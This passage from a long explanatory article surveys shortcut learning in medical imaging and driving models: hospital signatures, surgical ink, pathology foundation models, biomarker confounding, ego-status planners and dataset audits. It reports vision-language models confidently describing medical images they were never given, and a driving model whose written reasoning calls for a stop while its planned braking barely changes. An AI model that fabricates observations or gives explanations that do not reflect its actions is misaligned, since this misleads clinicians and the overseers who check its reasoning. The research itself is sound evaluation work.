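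Findings about everyday photographs do not carry over to medicine either. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet50 design on five medical datasets, disrupting shape generally did less harm than it had on everyday photographs, and removing colour did much more, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Relying on colour is reasonable for skin lesions and stained tissue, because doctors use it there too. Burgert and colleagues cite skin-lesion researchers who warn that pushing a medical network towards shape to make it more human-like could make it worse at its task.

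## Which shortcuts have been found in medical imaging models?

Researchers have found that medical imaging models can rely on misleading cues. Some are by-products of how a hospital made or stored the image. Others are real features of the patient or the tumour that often accompany what the model is meant to detect. These biological cues are harder to judge because they may hold at every hospital and still fail for particular patients.

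### Models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied the pneumonia model that responded to a metal token. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at a network in Indiana.

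A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 overstated how well it detected pneumonia within either original hospital, since it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH's. Ranking the combined X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861, because more than nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai.

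Another network, trained to identify the hospital, did so correctly for over 99.9% of X-rays from those two systems. To test whether pneumonia models used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
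|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the models scored on films from the two hospital systems they were trained on, but their scores on films from Indiana never improved. This is good evidence that the models used the hospital a film came from as a cue. It is less certain how much this harmed their performance elsewhere, because the Indiana films included only 39 pneumonia cases.

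Removing the token would not have solved the problem. The network divided each film into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the film as the NIH's with at least 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital does not avoid the problem either. A network correctly identified whether each portable film tested came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The researchers inspected the images by hand and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's films were stored with black and white reversed.

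Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers trained models on films of infected patients from one source and films of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model using 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Its performance fell by half on films from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish films also did badly elsewhere, even though their positive and negative films came from the same region.

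Attribution maps highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between a COVID-positive X-ray and a COVID-negative one. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect on either X-ray. They also trained a generative model to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a genuine sign of the disease, but it often changed the letters and image borders too.

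Some shortcuts can go undetected when a model is tested at another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from new hospitals. If men were more often infected at both places, a model that relied on sex would do well at both without detecting the disease.

### Ink, beans and beer

Doctors often mark suspicious moles with a purple surgical pen, so a classifier can learn to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a classifier sold in Europe. On 107 harmless moles, it raised 17 false alarms without ink and 58 with ink. It caught 22 of 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it. The lesions were the same in both tests, so the ink is the most likely explanation for the extra false alarms. Cropping the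 images to exclude the ink reduced the false alarms to three.

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose traits that a knee X-ray should not reveal. They trained networks to predict from the X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, and reached AUCs of 0.63 and 0.73. A summary from NYU describes the accuracy as high, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls it moderate, which seems fairer. The networks' attribution maps could have given a reader the false impression that some part of the knee was responsible for the predictions.

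Eating habits vary with sex, age and region, all of which can affect an X-ray through either the body or the local equipment. The beer result could therefore reflect both real anatomy and incidental differences in how the X-rays were taken. Readers can spot the problem here because the question is absurd, but if the same network had predicted a plausible disease with an AUC of 0.73, they might well have taken it for a discovery.

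### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Recent work has also found the hospital problem in much larger models. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained and scanned. A pathology *foundation model* is a large network pretrained on many such images, usually without diagnoses attached. It turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers, and developers build simpler classifiers that take those numbers as input.

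Pretraining without labels changes how a shortcut arises. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that these training methods capture any differences in the data, including staining and scanning. A foundation model can therefore encode which hospital a slide came from, even if the hospital doesn't predict disease. This information becomes a shortcut later, when someone trains a classifier on slides where hospital and diagnosis are correlated.

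An earlier study by some of the same researchers shows how to measure this. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types from five centres. For each patch they found the 50 others that a model represented most similarly. Their *robustness index* adds up the matches over all patches:

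$$R_{50} = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

A value above 1 means that patches group more by cancer type than by hospital. Of ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's numbers identified the hospital for 99.3% of patches and the cancer type for 83%.

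These figures show that the models encode the hospital. To test whether this affected decisions, de Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its closest matches, so they could trace every error to the examples that caused it. For the two cancers with slides from all five centres, a fifth of those examples would have come from the patch's own hospital by chance. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest examples came from there.

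Kömen and colleagues extended this work with PathoROB, a public benchmark covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. They tested 20 foundation models and found weaknesses in all of them. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, the hospital an image came from could be identified from the models' numbers with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

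PathoROB uses a revised index with a maximum of 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, with a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data. More data may help because it comes from more hospitals, but a correlation across 20 models cannot separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the number of hospitals. The rankings seem dependable. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) used a different measure on 20 models and found that their order was similar across three benchmarks (a correlation of about 0.90).

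Developers have since begun training models to reduce the hospital's influence on which patches they treat as similar. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) brought models to about 0.9. A higher index means less influence, but a classifier might still be able to identify the hospital from the information that remains.

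### When the cue is real biology

A *biomarker* is a measurable property of a tumour, such as a gene mutation, that can guide treatment. Detecting one usually requires a separate laboratory test, so a model that could read it from an ordinary stained slide would save time and money. Dawood and colleagues (2026) examined such models in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*). They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*.

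A model can predict mutations in the BRAF gene in colorectal cancer fairly well by detecting microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which a tumour accumulates errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. BRAF mutations often occur together with MSI, which can leave visible signs in the tissue, including immune cells that have moved into the tumour.

Invented figures for 1,000 tumours show how well this can work:

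| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| **MSI** | 60 | 90 |
| **No MSI** | 40 | 810 |

A model that detects MSI perfectly but has no other information about BRAF would have an AUC of 0.75 for BRAF mutations. If it predicted "mutated" whenever it found MSI, it would be right for 870 of the 1,000 tumours and wrong for the 130 that have only one of the two biomarkers. Within either row of the table, its AUC would be 0.5, the same as chance.

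Dawood and colleagues looked for this pattern by testing models within subgroups, such as only MSI-positive tumours or only high-grade breast cancers, and found that accuracy fell substantially. They also compared the models with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer looks. On some tasks the models scored just over 80%, while grade alone scored about 75%. The models may have found some information beyond grade, but much less than their scores alone suggest.

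Confusing MSI with BRAF matters because the two biomarkers can call for different treatments. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the researchers' warning that a model unable to separate them "lacks clinical utility", even if its overall AUC is high.

This kind of cue is harder to judge than a metal token. A test at another hospital can expose a model's reliance on the token, but the link between BRAF and MSI comes from tumour biology, so it will probably appear at other hospitals too, and a model that relies on it could pass the test. An attribution map may not help either, because it would highlight real tumour tissue.

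Subgroup tests can also penalise a model that has learned a genuine effect of a mutation. Suppose the mutation itself makes tumour cells look more abnormal. Grade would then be part of the visible evidence for the mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade would remove that evidence. The model would do worse, just as it would if it had learned a feature that merely tends to occur with the mutation. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need to know what causes what, which labelled slides alone do not show.

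As with the pacemaker on a chest film, how much this shortcut matters also depends on how the model is used. A model that detects MSI when it is supposed to detect BRAF mutations could still help a researcher decide which samples to send for genetic testing, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a patient's drug.

Slides may still contain molecular information. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* reviewed 110 studies and concluded that together they support the idea that models can extract it. Dawood and colleagues dispute the narrower claim that a high overall score shows which biomarker a model has detected.

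### Answers without an image

A vision-language model answers written questions about images, and the wording of a question can become a shortcut. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions about images without supplying any images. The questions covered 20 categories, several of them medical. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. The researchers call such a description a *mirage*. Google's Gemini-3-Pro, for example, reported an acute stroke on a brain scan it had not been given.

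In another test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to make diagnoses from five types of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It reported diseases more often than normal findings, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma. The test was harsh because the prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, but something similar could happen in practice if an upload failed and the software still recorded an attachment.

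The models also did well on standard tests without the images, with four models keeping 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average across six benchmarks. This share varies, as it does on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. Random guessing among its five options would score about 20%.

| Model | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% |
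| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% |

Without images, GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy, partly through lucky guesses. Of its accuracy above the 20% expected from guessing, it kept 57%, while Gemini-3-Pro kept 25%. Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. This is incorrect for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA, which by their own counts scored 32% without images and almost 37 percentage points more with them.

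They then removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 240. With images, the models answered only 15–23% of these correctly. This selection exaggerates how poorly the models see. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on about half of the questions, so the procedure discards many questions by luck. It also keeps the questions whose wording leads the models to a wrong answer.

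In the most convincing result, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not studied the patterns in the benchmark, so this was not a fair comparison of medical skill. But the model could only have used the text, so a high score on that benchmark does not show that a model can read an X-ray.

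Developers often check whether a model can answer from a question's wording alone by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when researchers left the image out without telling it, so this check can underestimate how much a model can infer from the wording.

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone cannot show whether it does. Supplying the wrong image is more informative. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives an example in which the model Aya-Vision-32B received a question about opacities near the right kidney with an unrelated picture. It answered that "based on the image provided" they appeared to be calcifications. The model evidently relied on the question, although one example does not show how often this happens.

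*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that ordinary training allows models to ignore images. The language part is already extensively trained and can answer many questions from the text alone, so the visual part receives little training signal, a problem called gradient starvation. If images lower the best achievable loss by only a tiny amount, a model that ignores them is almost as good as the best one, and more data of the same kind will not change that. Images improved accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points across the ten subject areas tested, so the danger depends heavily on the subject.

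Some of the textual cues are accidents of how people wrote the benchmark. Others, such as a patient's history or how common a disease is, are legitimate evidence that radiologists also use. Using them is dangerous here because the model's answer appears to come from the image, so a doctor may count it as independent confirmation of the history.

### Research models and marketed devices

Of these findings, only the one about surgical ink concerns a product sold as a medical device. The mirage study tested commercial models sold for general use, in versions from 2025 or earlier. Companies can use pathology foundation models as components of devices. Some of the PathoROB researchers work for one such company, Aignostics, which has used the benchmark to promote its model, Atlas 2. The benchmark and its data are public, so competitors can check the results.

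| Finding | Could people see the cue? | Where the cue came from | System tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, Zech and colleagues | The token, yes; much of the rest went unnoticed | Image acquisition | Research models |
| COVID-19, DeGrave and colleagues | Yes, once pointed out | Image acquisition | Research models |
| Skin cancer, Winkler and colleagues | Yes | Clinical routine | Marketed device |
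| Diet from knee X-rays, Hill and colleagues | Not readily | Probably both acquisition and biology | Research models |
| Hospital signatures, Kömen and colleagues | Partly, as differences in staining | Tissue preparation and scanning | Foundation models |
| Tumour biomarkers, University of Warwick | Grade, yes; signs of MSI, partly | Real but indirect biology | Research models |
| Missing images, Asadi and colleagues | The wording, yes; its statistical patterns, no | Benchmark design and real medical context | General-purpose commercial models |

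## Which cues do driving models rely on?

Driving models use some of the same cues as people, but often without the checks that people apply. Many also rely heavily on the car's own motion, which predicts a human driver's next action even without a view of the road. The evidence comes from public recordings and simulators. None of the experiments tested the software of a commercial driverless taxi or traced a crash on a public road to a learned cue.

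### Distance from a single camera

Lidar measures distance directly, but a single camera records only the direction that light came from. To judge how far away a car is, a person or a network needs a cue in the picture. One such cue is apparent size. If $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, $H$ the real height of the object and $h$ its height in the image, its distance is

$$Z = \frac{f H}{h}.$$

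Another cue is the point where the object touches the ground. For a level camera at height $Y$ above a flat road, and a contact point $y$ pixels below the horizon,

$$Z = \frac{f Y}{y}.$$

If a camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and is mounted 1.6 metres above the road, a 1.5-metre-tall car 20 metres away is about 52 pixels tall in the image, and its tyres meet the road 56 pixels below the horizon. At 40 metres, both measurements halve.

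Both cues give the right answer here, but they fail in different ways. The size cue requires knowing the object's real size, so a network could mistake a child for an adult further away. The contact point works for anything standing on the road, but it requires a flat road and a known camera angle. If the driver brakes and the car's nose dips by one degree, everything in the picture moves up by about 12 pixels, and a network that assumed a level camera would place the car ahead at 71 metres instead of 40.

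Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, tested which of these cues a network followed. They used MonoDepth, which estimates distance from one image, and KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. They cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into others, as if each car had moved up to three times as far away. They changed both the car's size and its position in one set of images, only its size in another, and only its position in a third.

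When both position and size changed, MonoDepth's distance estimates were close to correct. When only the position changed, its estimates still increased, but they were slightly too high and varied more. When only the size changed, its estimates stayed the same.

In experiments that van Dijk and de Croon cite, people judged distance from the angle below eye level, and a cube's apparent size also influenced them, even when they did not know its true size. MonoDepth relied on the first of these cues but not the second, which could have exposed an error in the first.

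The network also corrected only partly for the camera's angle. When the researchers cropped images to imitate a tilted camera, the horizon implied by the network's estimates moved by about 71% of the true shift. If its estimates for other cars improved to the same extent, a car 40 metres away would seem to be about 46 metres away instead of 71. This error is much smaller, but it would still make the car ahead seem further away just as the driver brakes.

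In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) tested 20 large vision models on six depth cues that humans use, including perspective, shadow and the way one object hides another. They froze each model and trained a small network on its internal values to do a task that needs the cue, such as finding the horizon. Newer models generally did better. DINOv2, which had no training on depth, ranked in the top five. Models that scored well on the cues also tended to estimate depth well.

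As with race in chest X-rays, this shows that the models encode the cues but not that their depth estimates depend on them. Danier and colleagues came closer to testing dependence by training DINOv2 further on the six tasks. Adding the resulting features to the original ones raised its accuracy on an indoor depth test from 87.8% to 88.5%. The gain is small, and the cue dataset included some images from the same indoor collection. The experiment also doesn't show which cue a current network would follow if size and position disagreed, as they did in the pasted images.

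### Shadows, surroundings and small patches

To use the contact point, a network must find where the object meets the road. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into street scenes, and MonoDepth treated both as flat road. When they added a dark shadow underneath, the network detected both objects, though it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors. It also detected a plain black triangle. When they reduced a car to its bottom and side edges, the network still detected an almost complete car, but without the bottom edge it detected two thin objects.

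Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, so in those recordings the shadow reliably marks where the car touches the road. The shadow is a *context cue*, which comes from an object's surroundings rather than the object itself. It may also act as a *patch shortcut*, a small region of the image that is enough to produce the answer whatever the rest contains. The images do not show how often MonoDepth would miss a real obstacle, because the study includes only a few examples and an object pasted in without a shadow looks unnatural. Safety engineers list such brittleness among their concerns about neural networks.

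Context could mislead a pedestrian detector in a similar way. In street recordings, people mostly appear on pavements and at crossings, much as waterbirds mostly appear against water, so a detector can reduce its loss by treating a crossing as evidence of a person. This would help it find someone half hidden at a crossing, but it could make it more likely to miss someone walking along a motorway.

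Ignoring context would not be safe either. A bus may carry an advertisement with a life-size photograph of a person. People discount it because they see the bus, but a car whose detector responded only to small patches might brake for it. Burgert and colleagues cut everyday photographs into nine pieces and shuffled them, and a standard network still recognised most of the photographs. This suggests that networks may be able to rely on patches alone, but it does not show how much a road-scene detector depends on them.

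### Copying the driver

Driving requires choosing actions as well as detecting objects. Many models learn to choose actions through *imitation learning*, in which engineers record sensor data and a human driver's actions, then train a network to predict the actions from the data.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses a thought experiment to explain how a driving model can learn the wrong cue. A camera records both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a network learns to brake when the light is on. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the car has started to brake, so the network never brakes. *Causal confusion* is the error of treating something that merely accompanies an action, such as its effect, as the reason for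 the action.

The car's previous action can mislead a network in the same way, even without a light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, published in 2020, calls this the copycat problem. Suppose a recording has ten frames a second and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. A rule that always repeats the previous action is wrong on 2 frames out of 600, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. It is right 99.7% of the time, but a car that wasn't braking when it started following the rule would never brake.

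De Haan and colleagues demonstrated the effect in video games by displaying the player's previous action as a number on the screen. In Pong, a network trained with the number predicted an expert's moves better than one trained without it, but played the game worse.

De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in the simulated streets of Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not. But when the two networks drove, the one with the history averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other, though the counts varied widely. It also needed more than twice as many interventions. They call this strong evidence of causal confusion. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment did not isolate what the network used the history for. The network may instead have performed badly just because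 its own driving produced histories unlike any in the training data.

Either way, held-out recordings gave the wrong ranking. A human is still driving in them, so the previous action still follows from what a human saw. The distribution shift begins when the model starts steering, even on the streets where engineers collected the data.

### Planning a route with no camera

For several years, researchers compared driving models on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. The usual test was *open-loop*, meaning that the model planned the next three seconds of driving without controlling a car, and researchers compared its plan with the path the human driver took.

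In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) built Ego-MLP, a small network that received no images, and compared it with two leading camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD. Ego-MLP's only inputs were the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle and a navigation command such as "turn left". The team left out the car's past path, which an earlier network, AD-MLP, had also received, because a human driver had produced it.

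| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Plans that hit another road user | Plans that hit the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no images | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, images and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, images and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same VAD, blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD trained without its own motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
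| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

On the first two measures, the standard ones, Ego-MLP roughly matched the camera-based planners. This is mainly because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, so its current motion is a good predictor of its path over the next three seconds. On the third measure, which Li and colleagues added, Ego-MLP did worse than both planners.

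They describe VAD's planning as largely unaffected by blank images. That is true of the usual score, which measures distance from the human's path, but the collision rate rose by more than half. They also found that halving the speed reported to VAD raised its average error to 3.19 metres, and they treat this sensitivity as a safety risk. Sensitivity to speed is not a fault by itself, since any good planner needs to know how fast the car is going. The blank-image test is more worrying because VAD could no longer detect any objects, yet its usual score barely changed.

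### Newer tests and driving from memory

Researchers responded with harder tests. NAVSIM (2024) uses real recordings but leaves out scenes that a planner could solve by keeping its current motion. It simulates each plan for four seconds and scores collisions, progress and whether the car stays on the road. A network given only the car's own motion scored 66.4 out of 100, while the best camera-based planners now exceed 90. Bench2Drive runs in CARLA, a driving simulator, and is *closed-loop*, meaning that each of the model's actions changes what its cameras show next.

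In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested whether a high score on these benchmarks requires seeing the current traffic. They replaced the camera images of a planner called DrivoR with stored information from up to ten earlier drives past the same place. This information includes the road layout and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but not who is on the road now or whether the light is red.

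| Input, besides the car's own motion | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| Neither | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 |

On both versions of NAVSIM, the planner lost less than three points without seeing the traffic. Löwens and colleagues examined scenes where the planner had correctly stopped at a crossing or a red light. In most of them the human driver was already braking when the test began, so the planner could tell from the car's own motion that it should brake, and from the memory of the crossing that it should keep braking. The planner also drove more cautiously, which avoids many collisions in a four-second test.

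Bench2Drive removes the first of these advantages by starting every route from a standstill, and its routes are much longer. The planner with memories completed only 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. But length alone does not make a test useful. On mostly straight closed-loop routes lasting up to 56 seconds, the planner scored 32.2 with memories and 36.4 with cameras. In a further 21 simulated safety tests with extra road users inserted, the scores were 28.1 and 53.8. The most useful tests seem to be those that force the car to react to other road users.

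These results show that a planner can score well on NAVSIM without seeing traffic, but not that camera-based planners ignore it. *GeoVLDrive* (November 2026), a camera-based planner, scored 91.8 on NAVSIM v1, only 0.7 points above the planner that could not see traffic. Such a small gap is very weak evidence of how well either planner handles other road users.

Better vision can still improve the scores. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained three planners to make their internal features resemble those of a large pretrained vision model. All three improved on NAVSIM v2 and in a closed-loop simulator. Imitating an untrained vision model lowered the scores of the two planners they tried it on, so the gains came from what the pretrained model had learned.

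The details are consistent with the memory experiment. The TransFuser planner's score for staying on the drivable area rose from 89.6 to 94.1, while its score for avoiding collisions rose only from 97.1 to 97.7. Much of its gain therefore came from a better view of the road, which memories can also provide. Another planner improved substantially on both scores.

### Do driving language models use the image?

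Some newer driving systems build on vision-language models, partly because these models can explain their decisions in words. An explanation helps people check a system only if it reflects what the cameras recorded.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, asked 12 vision-language models questions about recorded street scenes, then repeated the questions with black images. On multiple-choice questions about what nearby objects were doing, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with the images and 59.5% without them. Guessing would give about 33%, and people who saw the images scored 93.3%. The question text included the camera and the object's position in the picture, which was often enough for a plausible guess. The researchers also rebalanced the answers to questions about the car's own next movement, because "going straight" was correct for 78.6% of them in the original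 dataset.

Other models did lose accuracy, with the largest Qwen2-VL model falling from 60.0% to 23.5% and Phi-3 from 54.5% to 17.5%. Scores below chance suggest the models may have declined to answer some questions, as a safe system should when its camera fails. A drop in accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how much a model used the image. All of these models are now old, and they were tested on answering questions rather than on driving.

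Vision-language-action models also produce a driving plan. *AppleVLM* (2026) reports a driving score of 59.2 with all its inputs, 29.8 without camera images and 2.6 with language alone, so it needs its cameras. This result may depend on the kind of test. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) degraded the images in several ways and found that the models' reliance on vision differed between open-loop and closed-loop tests.

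A single score can also hide that a model uses its cameras for steering but hardly at all for braking. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA driving model. They removed one input at a time on 120 recorded clips and measured how far the planned path moved. Removing the car's speed history moved the planned path about ten times as far along the road as blanking the cameras did. The cameras had much more relative influence on side-to-side movement.

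They then built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A simple classifier could detect the obstacle from the model's internal values with an AUC of 0.998, yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. The model encoded the obstacle, but its braking depended only weakly on that information.

Cercola and colleagues tested whether the model could plan a stop. They left its weights unchanged and added an outside constraint that pushed each plan to stop before the obstacle's exact position. The share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%. In all of the remaining collisions, the obstacle started 8 metres away, where a car or truck left too little room to stop. The model could therefore produce the right plan in most cases, but the obstacle had too little influence on its planning without the constraint.

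The model's written reasoning was a poor guide to its braking. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane raised the share of explanations that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but changed the distance the car planned to travel by only 0.41 metres. Someone who read only the explanations would have concluded that the model was responding to the vehicle.

The failure persisted when the model could replan as it approached. In simulations reconstructed from real drives, the researchers made the vehicle ahead stop. The car had to brake to avoid a collision in 24 of these scenes, and it hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of them.

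Every hazard was simulated, so these figures do not estimate how often the model would crash on a real road. The hazards were simulated because ordinary recordings contain few of them. Human drivers usually slow down well before they reach a stationary obstacle, and nuScenes has only a handful of frames in which a car is still approaching one at speed. In ordinary recordings, a plan based on the car's recent speed therefore almost always agrees with a plan based on the road ahead. More recordings of the same kind would add few examples in which the plan based on the road ahead is better.

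## How can tests of the data and of a model's behaviour reveal its cues?

The experiments with blank cameras and pasted cars each began with a suspicion about a particular cue. A team with a new model first has to identify cues it might rely on. The easiest place to look is the dataset, before training. After training, the team can hide, swap or blur parts of the input and measure how the model's answers change.

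### Auditing the data before training

G-AUDIT is a procedure that ranks a dataset's recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or the year an image was taken, by how easily a model could use them as shortcuts. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) developed it at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and describe it in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*.

An attribute can become a shortcut only if it predicts the diagnosis and also leaves a trace in the image. G-AUDIT measures these properties separately. *Utility* is how much knowing the attribute $A$ reduces uncertainty about the answer $Y$:

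$$\text{utility} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The published figures also include a correction for chance and a rescaling, so that an attribute that determines the answer scores 1. In the example of the scanner mark, half of the patients had the disease, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. Someone who knows whether the mark is present still has 0.286 bits of uncertainty, so the mark's utility is about 0.71. Strong links of this kind do occur in practice. *ShortKit-ML* cites work in which the model of scanner strongly predicted whether a patient had a hip fracture.

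*Detectability* is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image alone. The team trains a separate network to predict each attribute and scores it only on images not used in training.

A network can seem to detect an attribute that is not in the image. In *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of G-AUDIT, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) invented an attribute that had no effect on the images and assigned it more often to malignant skin lesions. A network still predicted the attribute well above chance, because it could recognise malignancy and infer the attribute from that. The effect disappeared when the team accounted for the diagnosis. For images, G-AUDIT therefore trains one network on the malignant cases and another on the benign ones. The correction reduced sensitivity only a little, since the earlier version still detected almost imperceptible noise.

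Drenkow and colleagues audited ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, for the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

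The cues of most concern are year, height and width, which can indicate the camera or clinic but are not signs of cancer. Networks could predict an image's original height and width even after the team had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. In the 2023 audit of a collection from two sites, the source of the image also ranked as the greatest concern.

Skin colour left a moderate trace but had no utility, so a network would gain nothing by using it as a shortcut on this dataset. The network could still perform worse on some skin colours, for instance because it had seen few examples of them. Age had utility, but doctors also consider it when they judge the risk of skin cancer. Someone who knows the disease has to decide whether a cue is legitimate or an accident of data collection, because nobody can tell from the two numbers alone.

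The utilities in the table are small. A utility of 0.05 would mean that a mark that is either present or absent matches the diagnosis in about 63% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, if half the cases in the dataset are malignant. To estimate how much harm such a weak link could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, varied its utility and trained a model at each level. They then tested the models on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark had utilities like those of year, height and width, the AUC fell by about 0.2.

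This is an approximate worst case because it assumes that the network can always detect the mark and that the mark's link to the disease reverses completely. A change of camera would rarely cause such a reversal.

An audit shows which shortcuts are available to a model, but not which ones it uses. Drenkow and colleagues found that a network trained to detect malignancy also strongly encoded the year (0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect). As with race in chest X-rays, this does not show that the network's diagnoses depended on the year.

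### Hiding part of the image

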